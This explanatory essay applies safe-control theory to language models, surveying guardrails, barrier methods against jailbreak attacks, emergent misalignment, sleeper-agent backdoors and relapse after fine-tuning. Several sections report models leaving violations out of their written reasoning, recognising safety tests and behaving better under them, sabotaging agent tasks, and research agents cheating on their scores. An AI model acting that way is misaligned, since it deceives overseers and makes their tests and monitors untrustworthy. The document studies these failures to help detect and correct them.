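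A simulator could supply all 29 updates without harming anyone. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) bounds how far a policy trained on simulated samples can fall short of its constraint. Slightly simplified, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}+2f,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $n$ the number of training iterations and $f$ the error that comes from having a limited number of samples. More computing reduces both terms, though slowly. With $\gamma=0.98$, the first term falls to 0.1 only after a million iterations.

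The bound assumes the simulator's samples follow the real dynamics. If the simulator underestimates the cost by 0.1, a policy that just meets its limit in simulation will exceed it by 0.1 in reality, and no amount of simulated data will reveal this. A live test of 1,000 episodes probably would, at an excess cost of 100. Without such a test, after 38,000 episodes in service the policy would have done as much harm as the entire live training run. The operator could also tighten the limit by 0.1 in advance, but would need to know roughly how large the simulator's error is.

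| Evidence | Excess cost in live episodes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 live episodes per update | 3,800 | noise, mostly near the end |
| Few live episodes at first, many later | 1,800 | noisy early updates |
| Logs, topped up with live episodes | 3,150 | uneven weights on old episodes |
| Simulator, then a live test of 1,000 episodes | 100 | difference between simulator and reality |

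### Irreversible harm and the people who bear it

All of these totals treat harm as adding up smoothly, which can make a crash look better than a recovery. If the car starts 4 meters from the wall at 8 m/s instead of 6 m/s, it hits the wall after 0.67 seconds with a cumulative violation of 2.1 meter-seconds, compared with 6.1 for the car that stopped in time and backed out. If the count ends at the crash, the crash scores better on both time and total violation. This can happen in training, where a simulated episode often ends when the system fails.

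One remedy is to keep counting harm after the crash, but then the penalty for a crash depends on when the count stops. Martin's infinite penalty avoids that arbitrary choice. But if every policy has some chance of causing permanent damage, every policy has an infinite expected penalty, and the measure can't distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in two. It works better to set a separate limit on the probability of irreversible harm and use the total only to compare policies that meet it.

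Zuo and colleagues recommend measuring total positive violation for power grids, where violations build up stress in equipment, and for automated anesthesia, where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm. The total suits the grid well, but anesthesia needs a limit on the largest single violation. A thousand violations of 0.01 and one violation of 10 give the same total, though the one large violation may be fatal to the patient.

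A total also doesn't show who was harmed. Chen and colleagues describe a choice between two treatments, one that is harmless but works half the time, and one that always works but always does harm. If at most 10% of patients may be harmed, the plan with the greatest total benefit gives the harmful treatment to 100 of every 1,000 patients and the harmless one to the rest. Each of those 100 patients is certain to be harmed.

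A fair lottery exposes all patients to the same 10% risk beforehand, which is a reasonable defense of using totals if the patients have agreed to the lottery and the harm is mild. The defense fails if the doctor knows which treatment is harmful when prescribing it, because an acceptable average over patients doesn't make that prescription acceptable. It is also weaker in training, where the risk is unequal. In the run with 1,000 live episodes per update, the people in the first 1,000 episodes bear 400 units of excess cost, and those in the last 1,000 bear about 21.

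Chen and colleagues accept some of this inequality. They allow mild side effects in a few patients to find a treatment that helps many, and they penalize small violations less than large ones. Their measure adds up harm across patients, but one patient's safety never offsets another's injury. An operator who also reports the worst harm to any one person gives those affected a figure that, unlike a total of 3,800, they can dispute.

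## What the theory assumes when it is applied to language models

Every measure of harm described so far relies on a number that can be read from the system, such as meters to a wall, degrees over a limit or the cost of an episode. A large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, comes with no such number. Researchers have still applied recovery theory to these models, and it fits them at two levels.

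When a language model converses or acts as an agent through tools such as a web browser, the state is the text so far plus the situation it has led to, and the action is the model's next output. In training, the state is the model's weights (its numerical parameters), and the action is an update to them.

| Term | Conversation or agent task | Training |
|---|---|---|
| State | the text and the situation so far | the weights |
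| Action | the next output | the next update |
| Dynamics | how users, tools and the world respond | how an update changes the model's behavior |
| Safe set | situations within the limits | weights that make the model a feasible policy |
| Hard limit | for example, no payment that the user can't reverse | for example, a violation rate at which nobody may run the model |
| Unsafe start | a shopping cart already over budget | a released model with a harmful habit |

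Correcting one conversation leaves the weights unchanged, so the next conversation can go wrong in the same way. Updating the weights affects all later conversations, including the kinds that went well before.

Nobody can compute a viability kernel on a grid at either level. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Researchers have to learn an approximation instead, as they do for robots with many joints.

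### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs while people use it. Most guardrails classify an output and block it if it looks unsafe. Blocking an output works as long as doing nothing is safe, but a model that stops steering a moving car can cause a crash.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces an unsafe output with a better one. They define failure by what happens in the world instead of by the wording of the output. A margin $\ell(s)$ gives the distance from state $s$ to failure, for example the user's budget minus the total in the shopping cart. Because the guardrail sees only text, it works with a summary $z$ of the recent text and actions, and estimates

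$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

$V$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best policy. It is the safety value from FAITH with the sign reversed, so the states with $V\ge0$ form the viability kernel, as far as it can be determined from the text.

One network supplies both the monitor and the recovery policy, which Pandya and colleagues call the fallback policy. The network learns $Q(z,a)$, the smallest future margin if the model produces output $a$ now and the recovery policy acts afterward. The guardrail lets the output through if $Q$ is positive. Otherwise, it replaces the output with the one that has the highest $Q$ it can find.

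Pandya and colleagues trained the network with reinforcement learning in simulators, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model already scores every possible next token, and training turns these scores into values of $Q$. Since optimizing for safety alone tends to produce gibberish, the guardrail may choose only among tokens that the original model rates as likely. The world doesn't change in the middle of an output, so only the token that ends the output receives the margin of the new state.

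The main test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed between obstacles, so it can steer but not stop. At each step, the guardrail reads a description of the car's position and answers a multiple-choice question about which way to steer. The table shows the results when each method drove the car by itself. In the remaining runs, the car neither reached the goal nor failed.

| Method | Reached the goal | Failed |
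|---|---|---|
| Policy that knows the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The policy in the third row learned from another language model's judgments of whether each action would keep the car safe. A policy trained the same way, but on judgments from the policy that knew the exact position, reached the goal in 81.9% of runs, so most of the difference came from the quality of the judgments. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not trained for this task, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the last two rows are weak evidence about today's general-purpose models.

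ReGuard's monitor accepted 99% of the actions after which its recovery policy could still save the car, but it also wrongly accepted 44% of those after which the policy couldn't. GPT-5 made the opposite error. It rejected 92% of the actions its own steering could not recover from but accepted only 2% of the others, so a guardrail like that would take over almost all the time.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to guard three open language models as they drove a simulated car. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, which they had retrained for the task. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a real car can't do. LlamaGuard did not raise the success rate.

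Giving LlamaGuard a good recovery policy barely helped. LlamaGuard's training labels covered only the next step, so it raised the alarm just before a crash, when steering could no longer prevent it. An alarm at the 5-meter line has the same flaw, because it triggers at the edge of the safe set when it should trigger at the edge of the kernel.

The shopping test is closer to recovery from an unsafe start. The agent has to bring a cart within a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. A cart is in the capture basin, and therefore recoverable, if its total minus the cost of its five most expensive items is at most $50. Suppose ten items cost $110 and the five most expensive ones cost $65, the cheapest of those being $11. Removing all five leaves $45. If the agent uses one removal on a $4 item instead, the lowest total it can reach is $52, so the cart can no longer be recovered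 even though that removal made it cheaper.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the model ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to establish much. A short program that removes the most expensive item five times would also save every cart that can be saved, so the test mainly shows that a language model can learn such a rule from outcomes.

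In the last setting, the guardrail could only advise the driver, which was another language model. With a cooperative driver, advice at dangerous moments cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that followed only urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard learned to sound more urgent with the second driver, for example by writing the recommended action in capitals. However, its prompt already contained the correct steering action, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could identify the safe action.

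Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they note that statistical methods can bound a guardrail's error rate after training. Their approach needs a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes, and each guardrail covers only the safety limits it was trained on.

### Barrier functions inside the model

Barrier methods intervene earlier than a guardrail like ReGuard, which acts on finished outputs. They work on the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token and that summarizes the text so far. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats this list as the state of a control system. It labels complete responses as safe or unsafe and trains a small network $b$ to be at least zero on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so a harmless opening sentence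 counts as unsafe if the response later turns harmful.

While the model generates text, BarrierSteer looks at the step $u$ from the previous hidden state to the current one, $h_t$. If necessary, it replaces that step with the nearest one that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t)^{\top}u+\alpha\,b(h_t)\ge0 .$$

This is the ordinary control barrier condition, and the theorem covers unsafe starts. Under a local approximation of the model, a violation decays exponentially toward the boundary of the learned safe set. The table gives the share of attempts that got a harmful answer from four small open models. The fixed attacks come from a standard collection, and the adaptive attack optimizes its prompts against the defended model.

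| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The decay in the theorem probably doesn't explain these results. At the default setting of $\alpha=0.01$, the condition requires a violation to shrink by only 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens. Even with a setting ten times weaker, fixed attacks on Qwen2 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The method may work mainly by blocking steps that lead deeper into the unsafe region.

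The success of adaptive attacks did depend on the strength of the correction, falling on Qwen2 from 57% at $\alpha=0.001$ to 3% at $\alpha=1$. But at $\alpha=1$ the model also refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 28% without BarrierSteer, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even at the default setting, its score on school mathematics problems fell by half, as it did under several competing methods.

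*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for keeping text at least a fixed distance from the toxicity limit. Its barrier grows without bound as the text approaches that distance, so the method again needs a safe start. The prompt must already have more than the required margin, and if it has only slightly more, its score must be improving. Singh and colleagues do not address other prompts. They state that the guarantee applies to an idealized model and a toxicity score, not to the behavior of a language model in use.

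Their simulation used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only two tokens. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No trial crossed the limit, but about two came closer than the required margin of 0.1. Singh and colleagues suggest this happened because the computer updates the control at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous control.

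### Writing down the safe set

These methods all need a function that separates safe from unsafe. For a budget, the function is a subtraction, but no formula exists for a rule such as "don't help anyone plan a violent crime," so a network has to learn the function from labeled examples. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee then holds only if the learned barrier captures the property people intended.

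An approximate definition of harm can be good enough if its error is bounded. Singh and colleagues show that if a learned score differs from the true one by at most $\eta$ everywhere, a filter that keeps a margin larger than $\eta$ on the learned score also satisfies the true limit. For example, with an error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.1, the true score retains a margin of at least 0.05. However, the bound has to hold in every state the system can reach, and an attacker searches for the states where the error is largest. The argument also requires a true score to compare with. Singh and colleagues apply it to two classifiers, but nobody can calculate how far a classifier is from what people mean by harm.

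A stronger reply is that many important limits concern outcomes that a program can check, such as how much money an agent spends, which files it deletes and where it sends data. The safe set is then as clearly defined as it is for distance to a wall. Pandya and colleagues chose tests with outcomes of this kind, and they describe how to specify safety for AI systems in general as an open research area.

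Defining a safe set of weights is harder, because the expected cost depends on who uses the model. With the same weights and no defense, Llama2-7B gave harmful answers to 6% of the fixed attacks and 72% of the adaptive ones. If the limit is 10%, the model is feasible when users make only the fixed attacks but far from feasible when they make the adaptive ones. Someone has to decide which users the expectation covers, and users can change their methods after release.

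### Measuring the violation of an unsafe model

An update rule can reduce only violations that are measured. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for problems. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning includes a shortcut, a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

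Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, 900 openly and 100 silently, and takes 360 openly and 200 silently afterward. The shortcuts visible in its written reasoning have fallen by 60%, but the total has fallen by only 44%, and the number of silent shortcuts has doubled.

In the notation of the parameter methods, let the true violation be $g=m+s$, where $m$ is the part developers can see and $s$ is the silent part. A safe gradient flow that uses $m$ makes $m$ decay exponentially but guarantees nothing about $s$, and an update that lowers $m$ may raise $s$. More data doesn't help, because it reduces only random errors, and a silent violation is missing from the data of every episode.

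*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason to expect such updates. For example, an agent might earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule adds 10 to the reward and the penalty is 50, a violation raises expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the average violation lowers expected reward, but any method caught less than 20% of the time still raises it. Further training can teach the agent such a method, so Baum concludes that more training can make the system less safe. The analysis shows what optimization can favor but does not establish how often real models learn it.

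Violations may also be getting easier to hide. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can work out more without writing can leave more out of its written reasoning.

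The best reply is to keep measurement separate from training. If developers never penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, training puts no direct pressure on the model to leave things out. Leaving things out is also still difficult in long texts. The institute's researchers found that models told to omit certain content from their reasoning had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words, but they have no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use.

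Developers can also measure outcomes, such as an overspent budget, which shows in the account regardless of what the model wrote. Monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. The assumption is therefore reasonable for harms that leave a record outside the model, but weak for harms such as a subtly wrong analysis that nobody checks.

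### Finding a small change that helps

The parameter methods also assume that some small change to the weights reduces the violation. A model with billions of weights can change in so many directions that it seems unlikely to reach an infeasible stationary point, where no small change helps. This is a good argument that a helpful update exists, but it doesn't show that the learner will find it.

In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows slightly faster than the number of parameters. Their navigation policy had 800 parameters. With everything else equal, a model with a billion weights would need about 3 million times as many episodes per update, and training just a million added parameters would need about 2,000 times as many. Developers routinely train large models with far less data, so the bound is much too pessimistic in practice,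 but they do so without the theorem's guarantee.

Rare violations make the search harder. If a model does something harmful in one of 10,000 conversations, a million conversations contain about 100 examples to learn from. Developers can collect examples faster by writing prompts that provoke the behavior, but the update then fits those prompts and may not work on others. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, one method that trains small additions to the weights, Circuit Breaker, cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 51% to 30% on Ministral but left it at 24% on Qwen2.

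An update must also avoid breaking other constraints. If excessive refusal counts as a violation, the stronger settings of BarrierSteer reduced one kind of violation but increased another. The default setting, however, greatly reduced successful attacks on Qwen2 while raising refusals of harmless requests by only 2 percentage points. Small corrections may therefore improve compliance with one constraint with little harm to the other, but developers have to test how large a correction can be before this stops being true.

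Developers also don't have to rely on small changes, because they can save a copy of the weights, test a large change in a secure environment, and restore the copy if the result is worse.

### Behavior under test

Testing before release is useful only if a model acts the same in the test as in service. A car's brakes work the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model may not. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognize a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK institute also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, as 凤凰网 reports.

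Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests as tests and always follows the rule in those. It then breaks the rule in 1% of tests and passes if the limit is 2%. Running a million tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%. The developer could correct the estimate by dividing it by the share of tests the model doesn't recognize, but would have to know that share.

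Training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. Baum argues that if a model can distinguish safety training from training on tasks, it can learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble safety training. In control terms, the policy is safe in one region of the state space and unsafe in another, and all the measurements come from the safe region.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* gives the most direct reply. To deceive its developers successfully, a model must be able to work out its situation and get around oversight. A model that fails tests of both abilities very likely can't deceive its developers, so they can trust their other tests. The paper makes this case for the latest Gemini models at the time. The reasoning is sound for weak models but becomes less convincing as models improve, and OpenAI's finding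 suggests that at least one of the abilities is now common. Developers also need evidence that the model didn't fail these tests on purpose.

Developers can also monitor the model during real tasks, where there is no test to recognize, though the model may still notice the monitor. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehavior. The drawback is that any violations then happen during real work. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the developer has to observe about 30,000 tasks.

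*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which suggests that developers can reduce such behavior. How much of the reduction carries over to ordinary use depends on whether the models could tell that someone was checking.

### Which guarantees carry over

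The theory's guarantees still hold when ordinary software enforces a limit it can calculate. A payment system that rejects any cart over $50 keeps the user within budget whatever the language model outputs, and a few lines of code can determine which carts are still recoverable. In this case the state, the dynamics and the safe set are all known, so the original proofs apply.

Negative results also apply to language models. A barrier certificate still can't cover a system that starts out unsafe. A learner without prior knowledge can't avoid every violation while shrinking its average loss of reward, because the proof holds even for problems with a single state, and training a language model is no easier than those.

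Many other results become rules of thumb. In the driving test, pairing a monitor with a recovery policy and training both on long-term consequences worked better than detection alone, but no theorem covers the trained network. Keeping a margin is sensible because learned safety scores contain errors, but nobody can say how large the margin must be. The measured part of the violations decays exponentially if the theorem's other conditions hold, but the total does so only if the unmeasured part shrinks equally fast.

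The guarantees that fail are those that rely on measurements of an unsafe model to establish its true behavior. They include the stated probability of recovery in one update, the convergence of the weights to the feasible set, and the bounds on cumulative violation. For example, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues uses recorded costs to decide when to stop searching for a safe policy. If a model hid its violations, the search would end early. The algorithm would then treat an unsafe policy as its known safe one for all remaining episodes, and its records would show no violations.

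## Whether retraining makes an unsafe language model safe

Without those guarantees, developers need experiments to find out whether a correction works. In most of these experiments, researchers first make a model unsafe on purpose, so they know what caused the fault. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, and compare how often it misbehaves before and after. The measured rate often falls close to zero after very little training. It is much less clear whether the model still misbehaves in situations the tests leave out, and whether the fault returns when someone trains the model again.

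### A broad fault that a few examples correct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behavior can produce many others. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, or 65% when the prompt resembled a programming task.

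Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the fault at OpenAI and then tried to undo it by training the faulty model on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were still misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, left 0.5% misaligned. Both corrections used about one fortieth as many examples as had caused the fault.

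On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became rarer, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model corrected with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another field mainly stop the bad behavior from spreading, while examples from the same field do more to reverse the behavior itself.

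This was a favorable case for recovery. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to such questions, and one short round of fine-tuning had made it misaligned, so retraining started close to a feasible policy. The researchers also knew which data had caused the fault and had questions that reliably revealed it. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

### Faults that survive outside the tests

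An earlier experiment had much less hopeful results. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted harmful behavior in models they called sleeper agents. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes these models as behaving well until a particular cue in the prompt switches on a harmful policy. The behavior persisted through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke the fault. One could object that the researchers built the switch deliberately and that ordinary training would not produce one.

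Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining can make an unsafe language model safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code examples. They also mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

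| Training of GPT-4o | Standard questions | With the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

The mixed training shows that a standard test can badly mislead a developer, who would see a rate below 0.4% and have no reason to suspect that a harmless formatting request raises it to over 20%. The last row, where training on good conversations followed the bad examples, is closer to a real correction. The rate with the instruction was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it, but that amounts to roughly ten answers out of 2,400, nearly all to two of the eight questions. The later training had removed most of the fault even when the instruction was present.

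Dubiński and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing what the model learns into two parts. It becomes somewhat worse in general, and also worse in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Training on good conversations directly counteracts the general change, but it does much less to counteract the second because those conversations contain few prompts that look like programming templates.

A more realistic fault proved harder to remove. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. According to the summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks.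 For example, a model that sabotaged 20% of its agent tasks before safety training could still have sabotaged 14% afterward while passing every chat test.

Far more of the fault remained here than in the GPT-4o experiment. One plausible reason is that agent work, with its tools and long sequences of steps, is less like chat than a chat question with an odd formatting instruction is. Chat examples failed to correct the agent tasks, but examples of good agent work might have succeeded.

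Anthropic had more success with a change to the original training, called inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. Cheating then no longer counts as disobedience, so the model is less likely to generalize from it to other bad behavior. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models. But the prompt has to be in place while the model is learning to cheat, so the method prevents misalignment rather than correcting it in a finished model.

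It can also leave a switch behind, a prompt that brings the unsafe behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they asked for the model's name in that format, it identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. They repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction in the prompt, the Hitler answers almost disappeared in most runs, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought them back in some runs. In other experiments, conditions closer to Anthropic's weakened such switches. In one, training on the model's own answers instead of another model's cut the rate under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%.

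*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirms that learning to cheat can cause broad misalignment and that inoculation prompting reduces it. It also tests fine-tuning the model on invented documents meant to give it beliefs that would prevent this effect. The model appeared to have adopted the beliefs in behavioral tests, but it still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat. Its behavior in those tests poorly predicted how it would respond to further training.

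### Tests that the model recognizes

In the experiments so far, the tests missed a fault because they lacked the right cue. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported training models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information from the user. Covert actions became much rarer in the tests, but the models could sometimes tell that the situation was artificial. It is therefore unclear whether they gave up covert actions or only learned to avoid them when somebody might be checking. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), citing this work, calls test recognition a standing problem for experiments on scheming, which means a model hiding its aims from its overseers.

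*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test unprompted, and by asking it to tell test records from records of real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Counting mentions is easy to do with a corrected model, but a low count can be misleading. *Training Natural Schemers* examines a model whose behavior depends on whether it is under oversight. By one benchmark's count, that model mentioned tests in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a control, so the model with the hidden fault looked the least aware of being tested.

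A more direct approach is to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether its behavior gets worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with two models and found no increase in self-preserving choices in either. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that models behave well only when they think they are being tested. One of the models, Qwen3-30B, made self-preserving choices 33.2% of the time before the intervention. The rate fell to 22.4% and 27.0% when the researchers pushed the representation in opposite directions, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model. The experiment also did not start from a model whose behavior had been corrected, which is the case that matters for covert actions.

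### Ten faults and an automated search for corrections

In all these corrections, human researchers tried a few methods on one fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for methods and applied them to ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The models they corrected were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

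For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods had the faulty model generate its own training examples and used simple rules to label them. Running Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, or at most $960 per fault, excluding training hardware.

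Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behavior it closed. For example, raising a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests of the same fault using the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

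The best method for each of the ten faults improved on the uncorrected model in a test that the agents had never seen. The improvement also appeared in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas, though the researchers could not test and revise theirs.

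But retraining can improve a model's score without fully removing the fault. In the flattery runs that Chen and colleagues used to study their own setup, the corrections closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. When the agents optimized a single test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, as one would expect if a correction affects only the situations being measured.

Chen and colleagues then tried a much stronger model, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training examples on it in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Rules set in advance excluded any set that made the model noticeably better at recognizing tests or more likely to refuse harmless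 requests. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many attempts and comes from the same kind of audit that the search used to measure progress.

The agents also needed monitoring, because they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks.

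### Relapse as a failure of forward invariance

Retraining never removed the faults that appeared under a special instruction or in agent tasks. In a relapse, by contrast, a correction brings the weights into the safe set, and later updates move them out again. In control terms, the safe set is not forward invariant under those updates.

How much invariance a corrected model needs depends on who trains it next. A developer who makes every update can test each one and discard it if the fault returns, so the developer needs only some safe way to continue training, as in a viability kernel. But anyone can download an open model and train it further, so its correction would have to hold under updates other people choose, including malicious ones.

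Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a fine-tuning update changes the share $S$ of safe answers. In the simplest version, which considers one token and assumes that safe and unsafe answers use different tokens, the change is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\,\big[-S\,c_{+}+(1-S)\,c_{-}+D\big].$$

Here $c_{+}$ is the chance that two safe answers drawn from the model have the same token at that point, and $c_{-}$ is the same for unsafe answers. Each is high when the answers of that kind are alike. $D$ is the influence of the new training examples, positive if they resemble the model's safe answers and negative if they resemble its unsafe ones. The other two terms in the brackets make up what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force.

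Suppose a corrected model answers safely 95% of the time and its unsafe answers are varied, with $c_{-}=0.1$. If its safe answers are equally varied, the rebound is $-0.095+0.005=-0.09$. If it has learned one stock refusal, with $c_{+}=0.9$, the rebound is $-0.85$, over nine times as strong. A model that answers safely only 5% of the time, with $c_{+}=c_{-}=0.1$, has a rebound of $+0.09$, which is toward safety.

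If the new examples match the model's own answers, $D$ exactly cancels the rebound, so relapse is not inevitable. If the examples have nothing to do with safety, $D$ is close to zero and offsets almost none of the rebound. A company could therefore unintentionally weaken the correction by fine-tuning a corrected model on its own harmless data.

Experiments on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters fit this account. Huang and colleagues trained models to answer safely and then trained them on unsafe answers. The models' safety quickly fell back to its original level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models recovered just as quickly when trained on benign data. Models that had learned from less varied safe answers lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used only a general set of harmless instructions.

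In a third stage, the researchers repeated the first kind of training. It took effect faster when the first stage had been longer, even though they had matched the models' test scores beforehand. Models that had been misaligned and then corrected became fully misaligned again after a few updates on bad examples. Two models with the same score can therefore relapse at different speeds, depending on their training history. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments support the pattern more than the formula.

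### The dispute over a return to earlier behavior

An older explanation is that models tend to keep the behavior they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity and reports that the more deeply developers align a model, the faster it returns to its pretrained behavior under opposite training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes elasticity to the amount of data, since alignment uses a tiny fraction as many examples as pretraining, and adds that larger models rebound faster.

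Huang and colleagues accept that models are pulled toward their pretraining but object that this can't explain why models with equal scores relapse at different speeds. The difference between the two accounts matters in practice because a developer can't change how much pretraining data a finished model has seen, but can easily make the safe examples more varied.

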